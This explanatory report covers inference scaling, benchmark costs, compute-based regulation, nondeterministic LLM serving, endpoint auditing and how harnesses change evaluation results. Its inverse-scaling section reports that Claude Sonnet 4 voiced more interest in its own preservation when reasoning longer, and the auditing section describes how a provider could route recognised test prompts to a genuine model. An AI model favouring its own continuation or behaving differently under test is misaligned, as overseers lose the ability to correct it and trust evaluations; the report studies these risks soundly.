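A verifier is anything that checks or scores answers, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker, or another model trained to judge. Small flaws in a verifier matter a lot when correct answers are rare, and beyond a certain number of attempts, only a better verifier helps. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.02, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. From 100 attempts, it accepts an average of two correct answers and 4.9 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is right about 29% of the time. From 10,000 attempts, it accepts about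 200 correct answers and 490 wrong ones, so a random pick is still right about 29% of the time.

Majority voting works without a verifier. The software collects many answers and returns the most common one. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time, a vote over many attempts is almost always right. But if the model gives the correct answer 2% of the time and a particular wrong one 30%, the vote is almost always wrong, and more attempts make a wrong result more likely. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it does not work directly for essays or proofs.

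### From repeated sampling to o1

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from various models and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench whose automatic tests can check every attempt, an open coding model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the chances must have varied widely from problem to problem.

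Brown and colleagues also tested school and competition mathematics. Coverage with Llama 3 models rose above 95% at 10,000 attempts, but the accuracy of majority voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after a few hundred. The Llama models produced correct answers that these methods failed to select.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to use a fixed amount of inference computation on competition mathematics. The researchers had a version of Google's PaLM 2 revise its answers in sequence, or searched among parallel attempts with a verifier that scored each step. The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-n selection, which keeps the attempt with the highest score, with about a quarter of the computation.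 For the same total FLOPs, a small model with extra inference could also outperform a model about 14 times as large, but only on questions the small model sometimes got right. On the hardest questions, more pre-training worked better, which fits the formula, since repeated attempts achieve little when p is close to zero.

OpenAI then released o1, a model trained to reason at length. According to the company's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. Majority voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The two higher scores combine long reasoning with repeated attempts, but most of the gain over GPT-4o came with a single attempt.

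### Sixty-eight open problems

Success rates on competition problems are now too high to reveal much about the limits of extra inference. Open research problems are harder, and their answers cannot have leaked. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 benchmark by Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal.

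The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The benchmark's verifier is very strong because a separate program, isolated from the model's working environment, confirms that the proof is of exactly the right statement and makes no extra assumptions. However, writing a proof in Lean can be so laborious that a model could find a correct argument and still fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI result whose written proof took 18 pages and whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem it relied on.

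Five models each made one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000:

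| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. Astra's chance of success clearly differed from problem to problem. It averaged about 7% over all these attempts, and if that rate had applied to every problem, the odds of solving problem 74 six times out of six would have been about one in seven million. Repeated attempts helped with problems 548 and 571, which a single attempt would probably have missed. More attempts may solve others, because a problem with a 20% chance of being solved per attempt has about an even chance of remaining unsolved after three.

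Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by the 3% success rate. Further solutions cost much more. The main run used Sol's prices as a stand-in for Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high, so the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. That run also solved Problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it was over the limit. The extra attempts, which cost between $180,000 and $200,000, therefore solved only two problems that the main run had not. Some of that money went to repeating known successes, so a search aimed only at new solutions might have been cheaper.

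Most of the cost came from failed attempts, while a successful one typically cost a few hundred dollars. OpenAI gave a similar figure for ten other open problems that Astra had solved. According to the newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each. This total is comparable with Epoch's $10,000 per solution only if it includes the problems that the model failed to solve.

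The results also soon became outdated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of its results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A single prompt can lead to many hours of computation, so this does not establish how much computation each result took.

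### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a study from Anthropic and other institutions, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In some trials they gave the models different reasoning budgets. In others they let the models decide how long to reason, sampled several answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty. Models tend to write more about harder questions, so across different questions, longer answers would be less accurate on average even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

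One group of tasks surrounded a trivial question with irrelevant details. For example, a model might be told that someone has an apple and an orange, given a probability that they are particular varieties, and asked how many fruits there are. With more reasoning, Claude models became more likely to use the probability in their answers. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on features that merely sounded relevant. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Accuracy also fell with longer reasoning on logic puzzles with many constraints. On questions about AI safety, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer.

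Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose such failures, so the results do not indicate how common they are in ordinary use. The models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, the results suggest that a larger reasoning budget can reduce accuracy as well as waste money. A developer who tests a model at one budget and deploys it at another may get lower accuracy than the tests showed.

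### Do the costs of new capabilities persist?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI will stay expensive to use because its progress increasingly depends on inference. He says reinforcement learning (RL) helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. In his view, further scaling of RL gives poor returns and will soon cost too much, which leaves inference as the main thing to scale up. Inference costs recur with every use, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter article by a single author, accepts parts of this argument and disputes others.

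Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while most of their improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. RL also improved the models at a given output length, but by less. Epoch's author agrees that RL makes harder tasks possible in large part through longer outputs, and that users pay for these outputs each time they use the model.

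The returns to RL are more disputed. Ord relies mainly on two graphs from OpenAI's announcement of o1. In one, about 100 times as much inference raises the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, about 100 times as much RL raises it from 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so Ord estimates that RL would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

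Epoch's author replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that there are few data points, and that a better training method can change the slope. In a published comparison at a much smaller scale, one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. That difference would close the whole gap Ord found, although nobody outside the companies knows whether it carries over to the largest models. Ord also cites o3, OpenAI's next model after o1. Its training curve fits his estimate. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. His comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is weaker support, because he infers GPT-5's amount of RL from the pattern he is trying to confirm.

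Ord claims that there is little room left to scale up RL, based on how much each increase adds to the total computation used for training. When RL uses 1% as much computation as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that leading companies were close to that point. But in Epoch's later Erdős runs, Astra solved two problems within a budget on which older models solved none. This is slight evidence that newer models still achieve more with the same budget, whatever the source of the improvement.

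People disagree mainly about how long a high cost lasts. An author at Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning and better hardware. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of the newer tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $2,000 in two years, and at a tenfold rate it would cost $500. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast.

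Epoch's author acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small distilled models do especially well on them and tend to be more brittle on other tasks. A model may also need to be above a minimum size to be a good general agent.

Both sides can be right because they describe different customers. Customers who want the same task done next year will probably pay far less for it, while those who always want the newest capability may pay a high price every year, for a different capability each time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a similar split if chips become scarce, with higher prices for frontier access and everyday users moving to cheaper models that soon catch up.

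Whether that premium is growing depends on what it is compared with. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether METR's time horizons have grown partly because developers spend more on each task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates spending more on computation for the same task from spending more because the task is larger and would also cost more if a person did it. In a direct reply to Ord, Redwood Research reports that for tasks at each model's 50% horizon, AI's cost as a share of human cost has not increased, and that horizons still doubled about every three months when spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

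If that analysis holds, it is the strongest evidence against Ord's broader worry, because it compares the cost of using AI with what the work is worth. However, it covers the kinds of task METR uses, and AI may be unusually cheap on those. The Erdős problems would be a harder case, but nobody has a good estimate of what it would cost to have a mathematician solve one.

### Rules based on training compute

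Several laws use training compute to identify the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, which gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) and its revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), argue that such rules can miss capability that comes from inference. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs might use 10,000 times as much inference and perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

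The example depends on how much pre-training a given increase in inference can replace. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Four tenfold increases in inference would then match 81 to 10,000 times as much pre-training, so his model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOPs. Even the lowest value is above the European threshold, but below California's.

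At the Kimi K3 prices given earlier, a short chat question costs about 1.4 cents, so 10,000 times as much inference would cost about $140. That is too expensive for a popular chatbot but cheap for anyone who needs a few very good answers. Ord therefore expects the problem to appear first on a small number of important tasks, and notes that these could include seeking help with chemical or biological weapons.

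DeepSeek's models show that the EU's training-compute threshold can separate systems with similar abilities. Before counting attention and later training, the 6N rule puts V4-Pro almost exactly at the threshold and V4-Flash at a quarter of it. Yet Flash can achieve similar results on reasoning tasks by thinking for longer. Longer thinking is only part of the explanation, because better training methods also let a model do more with less training compute.

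Ord himself makes several good replies to the argument. The gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and raising that limit takes substantial research. Models above the threshold can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems should still tend to be those with the most training compute. Ord concludes that regulators should adjust the thresholds but need not abandon them. Training compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can calculate it before release, whereas nobody knows in advance how much inference users will buy.

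European law already allows some adjustment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take inference compute into account. According to Ord, Article 51 of the AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it is below the threshold. Anyone testing for those capabilities would have to assume a generous inference budget, and the Erdős runs show how hard it is to choose one. Astra solved two problems with one attempt at $300 per problem, and five with more attempts and larger budgets.

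Ord also considers a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOPs, for models trained specifically to use a lot of inference. This would cover more of the relevant models but make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear. It also wouldn't address another gap he identifies. A company can use large amounts of inference to generate training data for its next model. This inference counts toward the EU threshold, but the duties he discusses apply only once the company places a model on the EU market. Until then, people outside the company may not know how capable its best model is.

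## Why the same model can give different outputs

The results of a capability or safety test are useful only if they apply to the system that people later use. This depends on whether the same request gives the same reply twice, whether the endpoint (the service that hosts the model) runs the version that the evaluators tested, and whether the surrounding system is the same, including the instructions, the tools and the handling of earlier messages. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a server can give perfectly repeatable replies from the wrong model, or the right model can do badly because the software around it discards its notes.

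### Rounding and the order of addition

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so at a temperature of 0 a model should always give the same reply to the same prompt. It often doesn't, because of rounding. Computers store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example:

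(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits. The exact value of 10²⁰ + 0.1 has 22, so in the first line the computer rounds the 0.1 away before subtracting. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains.

The errors are normally much smaller than this. Thinking Machines also added eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. A language model adds thousands of products for each number it computes and stores many of the results in 16-bit formats, which keep far fewer digits.

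### How other people's requests affect a reply

A GPU's cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. This can change the results of some programs, but it normally doesn't affect a language model's forward pass, although many engineers blame it for the variation in outputs. When Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

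The order of the additions depends on the batch size. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip, often use different methods for different batch sizes. A large batch has enough separate sums to occupy every core, so one core can do each whole sum. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial results. For four numbers, the first method computes ((a + b) + c) + d, and the second, using two cores, computes (a + b) + (c + d).

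Batch size rises and falls with traffic, so the same prompt may share a pass with seven other requests at night and 200 in the afternoon. The number of other requests can change the output, but their content doesn't matter. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same replies, but no single user can arrange that.

Splitting up a prompt, as chunked prefill and prefix caching do, can also slightly change the results. Suppose an attention kernel works through tokens in blocks of 32, and a prompt has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. The kernel needs five blocks if it handles the two groups separately but only four if it handles all 128 tokens together, so the additions happen in a different order.

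These differences change the text only when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. But once two replies differ by a token, the model continues from different texts, so the replies can diverge further.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Most of the variety must therefore have come from later near-ties among the 992.

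The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. For example, when computing attention over 1,000 stored tokens, such a kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of varying the number of pieces with how busy the chip is.

Deterministic inference takes more time. In a Thinking Machines test with Qwen3-8B, one GPU generated 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the default. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the code, so these are prototype times and may not be the shortest achievable.

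Batch invariance does not guarantee the same reply on a different type of GPU or with a different software version, and it does not make the reply more likely to be right. If a safe and an unsafe continuation are nearly tied, a deterministic server will pick the same one every time, and a tester who sees only that one cannot tell how close the other came to being chosen.

### When generation and training disagree

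Numerical differences can do more harm during reinforcement learning, where the training program recomputes the token probabilities of every rollout. The training program uses different kernels from the inference software, so the two sets of probabilities differ slightly even when the weights are identical. In practice, then, the rollouts come from a very slightly different model from the one being updated, although the usual calculation assumes the two are exactly the same ("on-policy" training).

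Tiny differences can accumulate over a long text. If the training program's probability were 0.1% higher for every token, then after 4,096 tokens its probability for the whole rollout would be about 60 times as high. Real differences go in both directions and largely cancel, but they may not cancel completely.

The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies a token's contribution by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the inference software. If the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.08, the token gets a weight of 0.8, because it appears in the rollouts more often than the training program's probability implies.

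Thinking Machines compared three training runs on mathematics problems, with rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens. Without any correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as a sharp rise in the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With importance weighting, the divergence stayed near 0.001 and training went smoothly. The third run used batch-invariant kernels and a matching training program to make the probabilities identical, so the divergence was zero, and training again went smoothly. This is good evidence that the mismatch can ruin a run, although it comes from one small model. It doesn't show that exact agreement works better than the correction, since both prevented the collapse.

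*DeepSeek-V4* describes a much larger system whose kernels are batch-invariant and give bit-for-bit matching results in pre-training, post-training and inference. DeepSeek wrote two kernels for attention. One processes each text on a single core. The other spreads a text over several cores when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek describes the overhead of this method in decode as negligible. If that is right, most of the 62% slowdown in the earlier test came from unfinished engineering. The guarantee depends on DeepSeek's kernels, so another company that runs the same weights on different software doesn't get it automatically.

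### Three faults that evaluations missed

Rounding can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens a model picks. A fault in the serving system can make the model pick a very unlikely token, or can send a request to a server with the wrong configuration. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how both faults occurred at Anthropic in August and September 2025.

The first fault was in routing. From August 5, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for contexts of a million tokens, and users got worse replies. At first, this affected about 0.8% of requests to the model. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong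 kind of server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than the average. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18%.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPUs. From August 25, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English replies, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

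The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected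 Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected two other models. The company now uses the exact method.

Anthropic gives shares of requests only for the routing fault, so nobody outside can work out how many replies all three damaged.

Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, did not catch the problems. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not change the final score. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so user reports seemed to contradict each other.

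A benchmark can easily miss a fault of this kind. Suppose misrouting lowers a model's accuracy from 70% to 60% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.08 percentage points, and if it affects 16%, by 1.6 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.4 points. An evaluation that runs on a separate test server would miss the routing fault entirely, which is why Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

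### Testing an endpoint from outside

Customers cannot inspect a provider's servers, but they can compare its replies with those of a copy they trust. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the method is to send the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model and then to measure how similar the replies are. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

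average similarity within the reference replies + average similarity within the endpoint's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

The statistic should be close to zero if both sets of replies come from the same model. Suppose each reply is one word. The reference model returns "hot" 60% of the time, "salty" 30% and "loud" 10%, while the endpoint returns them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. Two reference replies match with probability 0.46, two endpoint replies with probability 0.42, and one of each with probability 0.40. The statistic is 0.46 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.08. To find out whether chance could explain that value, the tester computes the statistic many times for pairs of samples that both come from the reference model.

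In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or a watermark, about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. They used a strict threshold, which should produce less than one false alarm among 31 endpoints. Some endpoints' replies differed from those of Meta's weights as much as a different model's would. A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse, and the test doesn't show whether the provider quantized the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the sampling code.

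Those results are old, but newer studies also find differences. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used questions with one-word answers, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favours certain answers, which can help identify it. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers offered the same model, their answers differed by more than Bruckner would expect even from different models. With the full set of questions, the method has an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the right threshold it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. That error rate is low enough for screening, but too high for accusing a provider on the basis of one test.

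Endpoints also change over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details when the researchers asked about suspected changes, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A cheaper method of detecting changes to a model uses the near-ties that make replies vary. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short prompts to which an endpoint gives more than one first token at a temperature of 0. They call these border inputs. A tiny change to the model is enough to break the tie, and the endpoint then gives the same first token every time. In controlled tests, the method scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of further training, on a scale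 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an entry in the public log of the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a newer one. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.52 a year. A provider that adopted batch-invariant kernels might defeat this method at a temperature of 0, since its endpoint would give the same first token every time even without a change to the model.

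All of these tests have limitations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. When only a fifth of the replies came from a substitute model, the test did no better than chance. Differences in inference software could also cause false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports a more powerful test that works better when genuine and substitute replies are mixed. It also warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

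### Quantization and refusals

Quantization can change what a model writes without changing its score much. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B produced nonsense where one provider's version produced plausible but incorrect code. Both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, so comparing their scores would not have shown the difference. Endpoints also failed the equality test more often on programming and instruction prompts than on prompts to continue a Wikipedia article. Gao and colleagues suggest that tasks requiring more knowledge may be more sensitive to changes such as quantization.

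Studies disagree on how much quantization changes a model's outputs. The same type of test detected quantization easily in Gao and colleagues' simulations but hardly at all in the smaller models in the 2025 study. The effect probably depends on the model, the prompts and the rounding method, so a result for one quantized model is weak evidence about another.

For safety, it is important to know whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests, but tests of whether an endpoint is running the original model do not measure this. Gao and colleagues compared texts and programming accuracy, and Bruckner excluded refusals so that a change to a provider's safety filters would not look like a change of model. An endpoint could therefore pass Bruckner's test and still refuse harmful requests much less often than the original model.

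Quantization is likely to have some effect on refusals, because rounding the weights shifts the logits of all tokens, including the few characteristic ones that usually begin a refusal. When a model is almost as likely to answer a request as to refuse it, a small shift can change which it does. Average scores are a poor guide to such changes. In a hypothetical case where a model refuses 99% of harmful requests before quantization and 97% afterwards, the refusal rate falls by only two percentage points, but the model answers three times as many harmful requests. Measuring the real effect requires testing the quantized model directly.

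Sampling settings can also change whether a model refuses a request. If the model has a 90% probability of starting a refusal, it will always do so under greedy decoding, but at a temperature of 1 it may comply in about one of ten samples.

### One model, two harnesses

Even with identical weights and settings, the harness can change a result more than any of the effects above. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals they must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

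The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when a conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a shorter version, which is called compaction. The two best scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the fairest comparison is along the rows of this table:

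| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run in the Standard harness, presumably because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to redo much of it.

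OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

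Which score is right depends on its purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under equal conditions, and now publishes both results. Someone who wants to know what customers can do with Astra needs the score from a harness like the one customers have. Comparing models on scores from different harnesses is a common mistake. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

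A weak harness is the more worrying error in a test of dangerous capabilities, because it makes a model look safer than it is. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would have seen Astra fail at many games that the same weights could win in a harness that handled past reasoning better.

A harness can also get worse after release. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes around the models, which themselves had stayed the same:

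- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting a very long time for replies. It reversed the decision on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a feature to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
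- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. After weeks of testing had found no problem, a broader set of evaluations included one on which the instruction lowered scores by 3%. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

The second change resembles what held back GPT-5.6 Sol in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, since in both cases the model lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. None of the three changes affected developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API, so testing the API would not have revealed the problems. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce them at first either.

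### What a safety evaluation has to record

A model's name is not enough to identify what an evaluator tested. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that an endpoint can pass every ordinary check of speed and availability while its weights, tokenizer, quantization, kernels, caching, routing or hardware change. An evaluation report therefore needs at least the following:

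| To establish | Record |
|---|---|
| Whether someone can repeat the run | Temperature and other sampling settings, number of samples, hardware, software versions, whether the kernels are batch-invariant |
| Which model produced the replies | Exact version of the weights, number of bits for weights and KV cache, provider, endpoint, dates |
| What surrounded the model | System prompt, tools, safety filters, reasoning effort, treatment of past reasoning and long histories, limits on time and spending |

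The number of samples matters because a safety claim is usually about a rate. If an evaluator draws 300 independent replies to a prompt and none is harmful, the true rate of harmful replies is probably below 1%. But 300 greedy replies from a batch-invariant server are one reply repeated 300 times, so they provide almost no evidence of the rate at the temperature customers use. If evaluators keep the full replies as well as the scores, someone can later check whether two versions with the same score fail in the same way.

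These records describe the system on the day of the test. If eight of 53 endpoints can change within 23 days, an evaluator who wants the result to stay valid has to repeat part of the test, including the tests of refusals, on the live service and through the same product that customers use. Other companies will host an open-weight model with their own kernels, precision and filters, so the developer's test results apply to those versions only as far as somebody has checked that they behave like the one it tested.

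An outside evaluator can record the settings, dates and replies, but usually cannot see the weights, precision or routing. The provider has to supply those details, and the tests described above can catch only some of the errors in them.

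## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

Even if an endpoint runs exactly the model, settings and harness that an evaluator tested, customers will send it requests that appeared in neither the training data nor the tests. A developer who expects good behaviour anyway is relying on an argument with roughly these premises:

1. The tests resemble use.
2. The model learned the rule its developers intended, and not a different rule that gives the same results in training.
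3. The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

If all three hold, good behaviour in training and tests is good evidence that the model will behave well in use, apart from failures too rare for a test to catch.

### New inputs and new answers

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those it meets in use. The term often also covers changes in the correct answers. If x is an input and y its correct answer, the probability of meeting the pair is

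p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first factor describes how common each input is, and the second describes which answer is correct for it. Either can change while the other stays the same.

Take a spam filter that classifies 95% of emails with few links correctly, but only 70% of emails with many links. If 90% of the emails in the test have few links, its accuracy is

(0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 70%) = 92.5%

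Suppose a customer installs the filter in an office where 60% of emails have many links. Its accuracy falls to 80%, although it is no less accurate than before on emails with many links or on those with few. In a different office, the mix is the same as in the test, but people disagree with the test's labels for emails with many links. In the extreme case, they want every such email labelled as spam and reject every one labelled as legitimate. The filter then classifies only 30% of these emails correctly, and its overall accuracy is 88.5%.

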